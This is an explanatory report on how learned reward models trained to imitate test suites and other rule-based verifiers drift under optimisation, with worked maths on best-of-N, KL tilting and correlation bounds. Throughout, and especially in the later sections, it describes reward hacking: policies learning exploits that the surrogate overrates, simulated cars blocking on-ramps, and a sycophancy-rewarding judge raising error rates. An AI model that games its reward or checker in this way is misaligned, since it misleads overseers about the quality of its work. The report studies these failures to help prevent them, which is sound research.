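# How learned reward models drift from the rule-based verifiers they are trained to imitate

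## What is a learned surrogate of a rule-based verifier, and why train one?

A rule-based verifier is a program that scores an output by fixed criteria. A familiar example is a test suite, which runs the code changed by a patch (a proposed change to a codebase) and returns pass or fail. A learned surrogate is a neural network used in place of such a program. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one on coding attempts that a test suite had marked. The network reads a new attempt without running anything and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which one can interpret as the probability that the tests would pass.

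A network like this can predict the test suite's verdicts well and still be a poor training target. If developers train a second model to write patches that the network scores highly, that model may learn to write patches that the network rates near 1 but the test suite rejects. Drift is the growth of this gap between the surrogate's score and the rule's score on the outputs of the model in training. It can happen even when the surrogate's weights are frozen, because the outputs can move away from the kind the surrogate learned on.

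### Policies, rewards and optimisation pressure

The policy is the model that produces the outputs, such as the patch writer in the example above. The base model is the policy before any optimisation against the surrogate.

In reinforcement learning from a reward, the policy repeatedly produces several outputs, a program or a network scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a rule as the reward. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared the final answer of a maths problem with the known one, or ran code against test cases. The update weighted each answer by its advantage, (r − m)/s, where r is that answer's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong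 one, then m is 0.25, s is about 0.43, and each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over the run, accuracy on a set of competition problems (AIME 2024) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Best-of-N needs no training. It draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) drew eight attempts at each software issue, had a surrogate judge each attempt three times, and submitted the one with the best average. The share of issues resolved rose from 55.0% with a single attempt to 68.2%.

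Both methods shift the policy's outputs away from the base model's, and the shift is usually measured by the KL divergence. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y from the optimised policy π, where π₀ is the base model. It is 0 if the two are identical. A policy that produced only the best eighth of the base model's outputs, in unchanged proportions, would have a divergence of log 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-N, the divergence has a closed formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it to place its experiments on a common axis. For N = 8, the formula gives 1.2 nats, which is less than 2.1 because the best of eight draws misses the top eighth about a third of the time. For N = 60,000, the largest value in the paper, it gives only about 10.

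Optimisation pressure is how hard someone selects or trains for a high surrogate score, whether they count samples, training steps or nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still measures it as a KL budget relative to a reference policy. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

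### Reasons to replace a program that works

The most obvious reason to train a surrogate is speed. In *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Material Estimation in Food Fracture Simulation*, Ramlal, Chen and Zelek (2026) looked for the material properties that cause a simulated orange to peel in a given way. One run of their simulator takes about 156 seconds, while one call to their surrogate network takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Their standard optimiser tried 5,000 settings for each target, which would take nine days on the simulator and less than a second on the surrogate.

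A surrogate can replace only the slow part of a verifier. *AutoC2V* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to translate C++ into hardware designs. Hardware synthesis, the step that reveals how large a circuit is, is too slow to run on every candidate during training, so learned regressors predict the latency and four resource counts instead. A real check still tests whether the circuit computes the right thing, and a candidate that fails it gets zero whatever the regressors predict. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a driving model, replaces a simulator's entire score with learned predictions, using a separate network output for each component, such as collision avoidance or progress. For software repositories, infrastructure is a bigger burden than running time because each repository needs a container with every dependency installed. Sun and colleagues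 built their surrogate to avoid storing and managing large numbers of these containers.

Sometimes a program that takes less compute would be enough. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* and found that static checking, which inspects code without running it, was a strong alternative to running tests. It improved three of the four models they trained and cut training time by up to half for some.

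Rule-based verification of code also requires good tests, which are scarce. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fitted a surrogate on solutions to 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, then used it as the reward on a pool of 44,000 problems without running any tests during that training. The policy's average over four coding benchmarks rose from 24.96 to 39.60. The SWE-World surrogate avoids running a container but can't be used where tests are missing, because its input, as Sun and colleagues describe it, includes the unit tests and a reference patch that the policy never sees. The jump from 55.0% to 68.2% therefore doesn't show that a surrogate can work without that information.

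A third complaint about rules is that a bare 0 or 1 carries little information. If all 16 answers to a hard question fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage formula gives each answer an advantage of zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. A surrogate's scores would still differ a little from answer to answer. On problems that do have good tests, training on the surrogate beat training on the tests themselves, by 1.55 points for a policy with 8 billion parameters and 4.23 points for one with 14 billion. Zhu and colleagues credit the surrogate's denser scores for this result. But the surrogate's training labels were still pass or fail, so when it ranks one passing solution above another, the difference reflects how closely each resembles the passing code it was fitted on, which may or may not track quality.

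The last reason to train a surrogate is that some training methods need the gradient of the reward, meaning the direction in which to change each pixel of an image so that the score goes up. A program that counts objects supplies no gradient, because its score stays flat and then jumps. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a differentiable surrogate to such rewards for image generators that work in only four steps. The generator's score on GenEval, a benchmark for following compositional prompts, went from 61% to 92%. Each iteration scores fresh images with the real reward and refits the surrogate to the results, so this case is quite different from one where the surrogate is fitted once and then left alone.

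Training with a learned reward model, however, risks reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward without doing the task better. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen this happen and because retraining the reward model takes compute. The company had already favored rules "wherever possible" in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), because they resist manipulation. Zhu and colleagues' comparison partly supports this caution. When they replaced the tests with each of two existing reward models, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 7.68 and 3.82 points lower than it did with the tests. Only their own surrogate did better than the tests, so the choice between a program and a network seems to depend a good deal on which network is used.

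### How developers build and use a surrogate

The systems above differ in almost every detail, but they follow the same sequence.

1. **Sample outputs.** Sun and colleagues let coding agents work on open-source tasks in real containers. Variety matters at this stage, since a surrogate that has seen only good outputs has no basis for recognising bad ones. Lyu and colleagues deliberately kept designs from the high, middle and low ranges of quality, 34,078 in all. Zhu and colleagues reused the answers that a policy had written in the course of an ordinary training run on tests, which range from poor to good as the policy improves.

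2. **Label them with the rule.** For a patch this means running the tests. In SWE-World the label is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, so a single failing test flips it.

3. **Fit the network.** With pass/fail labels this is classification. With numerical scores it is regression: Ramlal and colleagues minimised the squared error on 12 measured features of the peeling, and computed the reward from the predicted features. Zhu and colleagues used a third option and trained on pairs, one passing solution and one failing. If the surrogate gives them scores a and b, the loss is −log σ(a − b), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference enters the loss. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so a surrogate fitted this way ranks solutions but does not output a probability of passing, and nobody can check its calibration (whether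 80% of the outputs it rates at 0.8 really pass) without a further conversion.

4. **Check it on held-out outputs.** The 32-billion-parameter surrogate that Sun and colleagues went on to use in training agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of held-out attempts. Its precision was 0.779, which means that about 22 of every 100 attempts it accepted were false positives, accepted although the tests fail. It also rejected about 23 of every 100 attempts that pass, and those are its false negatives.

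5. **Optimise the policy against it,** by reinforcement learning, best-of-N or some other search.

This process is weakest between the last two steps, because held-out outputs normally come from the same source as the training outputs, and optimisation then changes that source. Outputs unlike those on which developers trained and checked the surrogate are off-distribution, and the accuracy from step 4 may not hold for them. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) introduces a testbed for this problem. Besides an ordinary held-out set, it has one with code from stronger models than those that produced the training data, one where the wrong solutions pass at least 70% of the tests, and one with edits designed to mislead the surrogate.

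### Three gaps

Once a surrogate is in use, any output has three evaluations: the surrogate's score s, the rule's score r, and the judgement h of the people who wanted the work done. There are three gaps between pairs of these evaluations, and they are easy to confuse.

The gap between surrogate and rule is s − r. In the orange-peeling study, a score of 1 means a perfect match to the target. After the 5,000-evaluation search, the surrogate's average score was 0.922, but when Ramlal and colleagues ran the same settings through the simulator, they got 0.781. In a compressed version of the search space, the result was much worse, with 0.498 on the surrogate and 0.028 on the simulator. Five simulator runs with identical settings had shown no variation, so each difference is entirely the surrogate's error.

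The gap between the rule and people is r − h. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR, an evaluation group, adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Rules can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because the tests reject working code and some because they accept incomplete fixes. A surrogate that copied those tests perfectly would have the same faults.

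The gap between the surrogate and people is the sum of the other two gaps: s − h = (s − r) + (r − h). Those two can cancel when their signs differ. For example, if a messy patch passes every test (r = 1) but no maintainer would accept it (h = 0), a surrogate score of 0.2 is 0.8 below the test result but only 0.2 above the maintainers' judgment.

This report is about s − r, the gap between the surrogate's score and the rule's. Because the rule still exists, we can measure this gap exactly after any amount of optimisation by running the rule on the policy's outputs. However, a slow rule still takes a long time to run, and Ramlal and colleagues validated 10 of their 20 test targets. Zhu and colleagues' problems without tests have no rule to run, so we can measure the gap only on other problems that have tests.

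Reward models trained on human preferences get their labels from people who compare two outputs and pick the better one, and no program can compute those labels. Measuring how far such a model has gone wrong after optimisation means asking people again, many times, because individual choices are noisy. Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive for a systematic study of overoptimisation, in which the surrogate's score keeps rising while the true score falls. They used a large reward model in place of people, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller models on those labels. They could then compute the "true" score of any output. This setup closely resembles training a surrogate of a rule-based verifier, so their results are relevant here. But the large model was itself a neural network, with the same architecture as the models trained to imitate it. A test suite may be harder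 to imitate, because one wrong character can turn a pass into a fail.

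## How faithfully does a trained network reproduce the function it is taught?

Knowledge distillation is the best-studied case of training one function to imitate another. A developer trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually because the teacher is too large or too slow to deploy. A reward model trained to imitate a rule-based verifier is also a student, but its teacher is a program rather than a network.

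A student network can be judged by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the teacher, or by its accuracy, which is how often it gets the task right. If the teacher labels a photo of a wolf "dog" and the student labels it "wolf", the student loses fidelity and gains accuracy. Research on distillation has mostly aimed at accuracy, and *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes treating a retained task score as the default evidence that distillation succeeded. Fidelity matters more for a surrogate, because every disagreement with the rule counts as an error in the gap s − r, even where the rule is wrong.

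### Networks that copy networks

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured fidelity mainly as the share of test inputs on which teacher and student give the highest probability to the same class. In the main experiments, the student was trained only to match the teacher's output probabilities, without the true labels. Often it also had the teacher's exact architecture, so the teacher's own weights would have made it a perfect copy.

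On an easy problem, reading handwritten digits, a student network closely reproduced its teacher. The teacher, a small network trained on 200 images, got about 85% of test digits right. When trained on enough images paired with the teacher's outputs, the student agreed with it on over 99% of test digits, including digits the teacher got wrong.

Extra training data did not produce a faithful copy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, when both teacher and student were a deeper network (ResNet-56). Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. The student's agreement with the teacher on test photographs rose but stayed below 80%, and its accuracy fell. The fall makes sense because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher, which only an imperfect copy can be, and it lost that advantage as it matched the teacher more closely.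 When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was more accurate than the student, extra data raised fidelity and also slightly raised accuracy.

Other datasets gave similar results. Agreement was 86% to 88% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and 86% to 91% on film reviews, where the only classes are positive and negative. Even these figures overstate how well the students copied their teachers, because two networks that are both good at a task will often agree even if they had different teachers. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled a student from a different teacher and found that it often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

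The students' disagreement with the teacher came mostly from the optimisation, because they failed to match it even on the images they trained on. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A lack of capacity was not the main problem, since doubling the student's depth added only 2 or 3 points of agreement. The choice of training data mattered a little, but neither fresh photographs nor heavy augmentation (rotating, recolouring or blending the images) raised agreement above about 86%.

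In the most informative test, the student started from λ times the teacher's weights plus (1 − λ) times random weights. With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution, but at 0.375 the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. The student was therefore capable of copying the teacher perfectly, but gradient descent found that solution only when it started close to the teacher's weights. A network trained to imitate a test suite can't be initialized this way, because a test suite has no weights.

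### More data helps, up to a point

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied how much data the student saw, up to 20 times the teacher's. As the data increased, the gap between student-teacher agreement on training images and on test images shrank roughly as one over the square root of the amount of data. But both agreement rates seemed to converge to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they did not tune the training settings for this experiment, so the exact ceiling means little.

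A teacher network's soft labels give a probability for every class, and those probabilities carry information about which classes resemble each other. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students on about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data. A student that learned from the true labels reached 35% accuracy, while one that learned from the teacher's probabilities reached 61%. Much of this benefit disappeared when they kept only the teacher's top choice. A pass/fail program gives only a top choice, so its surrogate will probably need more examples. A rule that reports a number, such as the share of tests passed, is a better teacher in this respect.

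The 2025 studies disagree about whether students that perform better are also more faithful copies of their teachers. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the students that gained most from distillation also agreed most with the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found mostly weak or insignificant correlations between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. On one set of arithmetic problems the correlation was −0.63. The results may be compatible, because Lanzillotta and colleagues compared students of one size trained on more or less data, while Ramesh and colleagues pooled students of different sizes, and their larger students agreed with the teacher less. Either way, good performance doesn't show that a student is faithful,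 so fidelity has to be measured separately.

Measuring fidelity also requires controls like the one Stanton and colleagues used. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. They compared each student with an independently trained network and with a student whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Students were often only marginally more similar to their teachers than these controls were. When students did copy the teacher, agreement rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Some of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, since networks trained without the teacher already share most of its correct answers.

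### When the teacher is a program

All of these teachers were neural networks, and a student of similar design could in principle match them. A program is a different kind of function. The following one counts how many scores reach a cutoff:

```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    return sum(1 for s in scores if s >= cutoff)
```

Now delete one character, so that `>=` becomes `>`, and run both versions on three tests.

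| Test | Expected | With `>=` | With `>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_passes([40, 75, 90], 60)` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `count_passes([], 60)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `count_passes([60, 80], 60)` | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A rule that requires every test to pass gives the original 1 and the near-copy 0. If the suite lacked the third test, both would get 1. A surrogate that isn't given the tests therefore has to detect the missing character and also predict whether any test covers the boundary.

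A network turns a program's text into a vector and computes its score from that vector by continuous operations. Two programs that differ by one character often have similar vectors. If the vectors are a distance d apart, a network that scores the programs 1 and 0 needs an average slope of 1/d between them. A network can have a slope that steep, but training tends to produce one only where the examples require it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 programs that look like `count_passes` pass their tests, and that the surrogate can't tell the other 5 apart from them. It minimises its squared error by giving all 100 a score of 0.95, which is nearly right for the programs that pass and badly wrong for the 5 that fail. Such near-copies do occur in practice. *Excision Score* (2025) reports that the bugs in HumanEvalFix, a benchmark for repairing broken code, are usually small and well localised.

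Other rules also switch abruptly between pass and fail. Under a two-second time limit, a program that takes 1.99 seconds passes and one that takes 2.01 seconds fails. If the correct answer is 1,024, answer matching rejects 1,042, even if the rest of the solution is almost identical to a correct one.

Long executions are also harder to reproduce, because one wrong step can change everything after it. If a network predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 100-step run entirely right only 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but accuracy still tends to fall as executions get longer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked language models to predict the output of short programs, and accuracy generally fell as the execution passed through more decisions, such as loop checks and if-conditions.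 *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether models could predict if a program would run or halt with an error, and reports that the accuracy of open-source models dropped sharply between short, human-written programs and longer, more complex ones.

The best models have overcome much of this. In the study by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both predicted 99% of outputs correctly on the original inputs. After small changes to the inputs, GPT-5.2 fell to 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. But on inputs that crash the program, Gemini 3 Pro named the right error only 49% of the time, although the prompt asked for an output value and may have discouraged that answer. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), models had to change compiled programs by editing their bits directly, where a single wrong bit can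 break the program. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs in which it saw only the bits.

So the discontinuity of programs makes them hard, but not impossible, for a network to learn. In practice, developers need to know how well a surrogate imitates a program at a size and cost they can afford.

### Predicting test results without running code

The Aletheia testbed covers surrogates of this kind. Venkatkrishna and colleagues collected solutions to competition problems in Python, C++ and Java from several open language models and ran them against tests. They then made lists of two to five solutions. Each list came from a single model and contained exactly one solution that passed every test. The surrogate reads the problem and the list and must pick the correct solution.

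They trained surrogates of three sizes on 50,000 easy lists. The solutions in these lists came from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every wrong solution failed at least half its tests. The table gives the percentage of lists on which the best training method picked the correct solution. Random guessing would pick it on 32% of lists.

| Lists in the test set | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
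|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Solutions from stronger models | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Misleading edits added | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |
| Wrong solutions that pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |

The largest surrogate loses only about 4 points on solutions from stronger models, which is encouraging for training runs in which the policy improves. It also loses about 4 points on the misleading edits, such as a statement that a wrong solution is correct, while the smaller surrogates lose 9 or 10. Such a statement doesn't affect the test results, so these drops suggest that the surrogates rely partly on surface features.

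The largest surrogate's accuracy was 21 points lower on near-correct solutions than on ordinary held-out ones. The near-correct solutions were shorter on average, so length does not explain the drop. A lack of similar training examples doesn't seem to fully explain it either. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues added near-correct solutions to the smallest surrogate's training data, its accuracy on them hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the difficulty comes from jumps in the verifier's output between nearly identical solutions, although nobody repeated the experiment with the larger surrogates.

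Venkatkrishna and colleagues also had the surrogates rank whole lists by the share of tests passed, which is closer to what reinforcement learning needs. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an uninformative one. The largest surrogate got 0.60 on ordinary held-out lists and 0.31 on near-correct ones.

The experiments removed one part of the full method at a time to test which training choices mattered. In the full method, the surrogate writes out its reasoning in up to about 16,000 tokens and is trained by reinforcement learning on its own right and wrong answers.

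- **Long reasoning** mattered most for large surrogates. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, average accuracy over the four test sets fell from 80.5% to 62.7% at 14 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 37.8% at 1.5 billion.
- **Learning from its own fresh answers** mattered most for small ones. Training on a fixed set of answers instead cost 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters but less than 7 at 14 billion, where it was also about five times cheaper.
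- **Learning from wrong answers** as well as right ones was worth around 12 or 13 points at every size.

The results differed on near-correct code. At 14 billion parameters, a fixed set of answers did slightly better than the full method (67.6% against 66.8%), and training without wrong answers did only slightly worse (65.2%). Shorter reasoning cut accuracy to 54.6%. It seems a surrogate has to work through what the code does to tell near-copies apart. That takes compute, and for a competition problem with a couple of dozen tests, running the tests would usually be easier. Venkatkrishna and colleagues acknowledge that such surrogates would be most useful where code is harder to execute, but they have no data on those cases.

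The surrogates were also used for best-of-16 selection on 1,055 other coding problems. Picking attempts at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and picking them with the real tests solved 26.2%. The best surrogate solved 24.8%, which is about 87% of the improvement that the real tests gave over random picking. A surrogate with large errors on near-correct code can therefore still be good at selecting among 16 ordinary attempts.

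### What held-out agreement establishes

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the rule on 950 of 1,000 held-out outputs. If these are a random sample from a distribution D, the surrogate's agreement on D is about 95%, give or take 1.4 points. A developer can expect similar agreement on the next thousand outputs from the same source. Whether 95% is impressive depends on the baseline. If 90% of the outputs in D fail their tests, a surrogate that rejects everything would still agree with the rule 90% of the time.

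A surrogate that agrees with the rule on 95% of held-out outputs from D can still have a much higher error rate on a particular kind of output. If that kind makes up a share p of D, the error rate on it can be as high as 0.05/p. For a kind that makes up half of D, that is 10%. The failing near-copies of `count_passes` make up 5% of D, so the surrogate could be wrong about all of them and still agree with the rule 95% of the time. Held-out agreement sets no limit on the error rate for outputs that D never produces.

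## Why can a surrogate that agrees almost everywhere mislead an optimiser?

Optimisation moves the policy towards the outputs that the surrogate scores highest, which may be a tiny and unusual share of what the base model produces. Whether this does harm depends on the surrogate's errors on those outputs. In the simplest model of those errors, optimisation does no harm.

### When errors only slow progress

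Suppose that the surrogate's score s and the rule's score r are jointly Gaussian over the base model's outputs, so that each score, and every weighted sum of the two, follows a bell curve. Rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Best-of-N then raises the rule's score by exactly ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, and the proof takes three lines:

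1. Write r = ρs + e. When the scores are jointly Gaussian, the remainder e is independent of s and averages zero.
2. Best-of-N chooses by s alone, so the e of the chosen output still averages zero.
3. The chosen output's expected rule score is therefore ρ times its expected surrogate score, which is the expected maximum of N draws.

The highest surrogate score averages about 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. With ρ = 0.9, the rule's score for the selected draw averages 1.59 after 16 draws and 2.92 after 1,000. The two scores drift apart, with the gap growing from 0.18 to 0.32, but more draws always raise the rule's average score.

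A weak correlation mainly wastes compute. With ρ = 0.5, a developer needs almost 3,000 draws to do as well as the rule itself would do with 16. (For very large N the requirement approaches N^(1/ρ²), which would give 65,536 here, but Reddy and Karmakar found that this formula overstates the cost by up to 24 times at small N.)

The assumption that prevents a decline is the one about e. It averages zero at every value of s, so the average rule score keeps rising in a straight line however high s goes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what happens without this assumption in *Whether or Where?* Let Q(u) be the average rule score of outputs at quantile u of the surrogate's scores, so that Q(0.99) describes outputs that outrank 99% of the others. The expected rule score under best-of-N is

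V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor N u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, about half of the chosen outputs come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that V can start to fall only if Q falls somewhere, and show that a fault confined to the top share δ of outputs has little effect until N is around 1/δ. If the surrogate is wrong only in its top 0.1%, tests with 16 or 64 draws will show little sign of the fault.

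Bell-shaped scores alone don't rule out a decline. A pass/fail rule takes only two values, so it can't be jointly Gaussian with anything, although the surrogate's scores may still form one bell curve for correct outputs and another for incorrect ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse this case in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If correct outputs score higher on average but the scores of incorrect outputs vary more, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero, because the wider curve eventually supplies the highest score. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

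N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and incorrect (w) outputs. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a difference in means of 2, N* is about 3,000. Halve the difference in means and N* drops to about 7, though the approximation is crude for numbers that small. The condition isn't exotic. When Yano and colleagues scored answers to maths and coding problems with several public reward models, correct answers had the higher average, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance.

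The correlation coefficient also predicts the size of the gain poorly when scores aren't jointly Gaussian. In a synthetic programming task, Reddy and Karmakar's surrogate had a correlation of about 0.50 with the real execution results, but at N = 4,096 it achieved only 32% of the gain from selecting by execution. Language models that judged real code without running it had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 74% of the possible gain at N = 32. The judges' scores were coarse and bunched near the top, which lowers an ordinary correlation without hurting the ranking much. A correlation computed from ranks predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4 percentage points. On the synthetic task it was still off by about 14 points, because that surrogate's errors followed patterns in the programs.

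### How a KL penalty reweights outputs

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The policy π then maximises

E[s(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is an output drawn from π and π₀ is the base model. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation pressure. (Some papers use β for the penalty's weight, which is 1/β here.) The best possible policy has a simple form:

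π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β s(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π₀ = Z π_β exp(−βs) into the objective. It becomes (1/β)(log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_β.

Under this formula, known as an exponential tilt, each extra point of surrogate score multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by e^β, which is about 20 at β = 3 and 22,000 at β = 10. Real training only approximates the tilt, but the formula shows what the objective rewards.

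Suppose that, on some prompt, 49.95% of the base model's outputs pass the rule and 49.95% fail it, and that both the rule and the surrogate score the passes 1 and the failures 0. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which fail the rule but get a surrogate score of 2. The surrogate agrees with the rule on 99.9% of outputs, and its correlation with the rule is 0.992.

The tilt multiplies the passing share by e^β and the exploits' share by e^(2β), leaves the failing share unchanged, and divides each by their total. At β = 3 the three weights are 0.4995 × 20.1 = 10.03 for passes, 0.001 × 403 = 0.40 for exploits and 0.50 for ordinary failures, so passes make up 10.03/10.94, or about 92%. The table gives the results for other values of β, with correlations calculated on the optimised policy's outputs.

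| β | Pass | Ordinary failure | Exploit | Mean surrogate score | Correlation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 0.5% | 22.8% | 1.22 | −0.94 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 31.3% | under 0.1% | 68.7% | 1.69 | −1.00 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | 97.8% | 1.98 | −1.00 | 6.7 |

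At first the optimiser mostly replaces ordinary failures with passes, because there are so many failures. Once few ordinary failures remain, the only way to raise the surrogate's score is to replace passes with exploits. The pass rate peaks at about 92% near β = 3.1 and then falls sharply, while the surrogate's score rises throughout.

The correlation column explains the turn. If we differentiate the expected rule score under π_β with respect to β, we get

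d E[r] / dβ = E[rs] − E[r] E[s],

which is the covariance of the two scores under the current policy. The correlation of 0.992 under the base model therefore tells us only that the first step of optimisation will help. By β = 5 almost all outputs are either passes that score 1 or exploits that score 2, so among them a higher surrogate score means a failure.

An ordinary audit of 200 samples from the base model would probably miss this, because the chance of seeing at least one exploit is only 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 samples. After optimisation to β = 3, 200 samples would contain about seven exploits on average, but by then the pass rate has peaked.

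Best-of-N gives a similar curve on this example. It returns an exploit whenever the N draws include one, so the pass rate is 0.999^N − 0.4995^N. This peaks at 99% with nine draws and falls to 90% at 100 draws and 37% at 1,000. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so the size of the error doesn't affect it. If exploits scored 1.01 instead of 2, its pass rate would be the same, but the tilt at β = 10 would favour an exploit over a pass by a factor of only 1.1, keeping the pass rate above 99%.

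Real surrogates can behave like the one in the example. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong answer. Their surrogate was a judge told to reward agreement with the user. Tilting the model towards the judge's scores at β = 4 raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. They computed the tilt exactly, by restricting the model to two possible answers, so the result shows what the formula implies, not what happens in a training run. Correcting the judge's scores on 256 answers sampled from the base model still left the error rate above 33%, because about 97% of those answers were correct. Their remedy, envelope sampling, directs more of the labelling budget to outputs that optimisation could make common.

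Exploits can exist even when a policy isn't trying to deceive the surrogate. Reddy and Karmakar searched sets of 32 attempts at coding problems, written by a model that hadn't been told to mislead anyone. On 13% of the problems where attempts differed in quality, at least one attempt scored 0.8 or more from the weaker judge and 0.2 or less on the tests. They used the test results to find these attempts, so best-of-N wouldn't necessarily pick them, but an optimiser could still find and exploit such errors.

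### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the same pattern. A proxy reward correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The two correlate under normal driving. The optimised cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps was stuck.

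They also prove how much a correlation is worth after optimisation. In our notation, with σ_r and σ_s for the standard deviations of the two scores under the base model,

(gain in r)/σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in s)/σ_s − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the optimised policy's outputs. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² grows much faster when the policy concentrates on outputs that were rare in the base model. In the worked example, as β rises from 3 to 5 to 10, KL rises from 0.6 to 1.5 to 6.7 nats, and χ² rises from about 2 to 52 to 955.

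The bound is tight here. It guarantees a pass rate of at least 90.0% at β = 3 (the real rate is 91.7%), 76.6% at β = 5 (really 76.7%) and 2.1% at β = 10 (really 2.2%). So a correlation supports a prediction if we combine it with a measure of how far the policy has moved.

The bound requires the exact correlation. An audit of 200 samples has an 82% chance of containing no exploits, and in that case the sample correlation is exactly 1. The true correlation is 0.992, and the exploits account for the entire difference. With a correlation of 1, the χ² term vanishes and the bound implies that the rule's score will rise as much as the surrogate's. At β = 5, that would be a pass rate of 122%.

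### What capping the surrogate changes

The rule never gives more than 1, so an average surrogate score of 1.22 at least shows that something is wrong. The obvious repair is to cap the surrogate at 1. Exploits and correct answers then get the same score, so the tilt multiplies both by the same factor. This solves the problem on the example prompt, where the pass rate never falls as β grows and approaches 0.4995/0.5005, or 99.8%.

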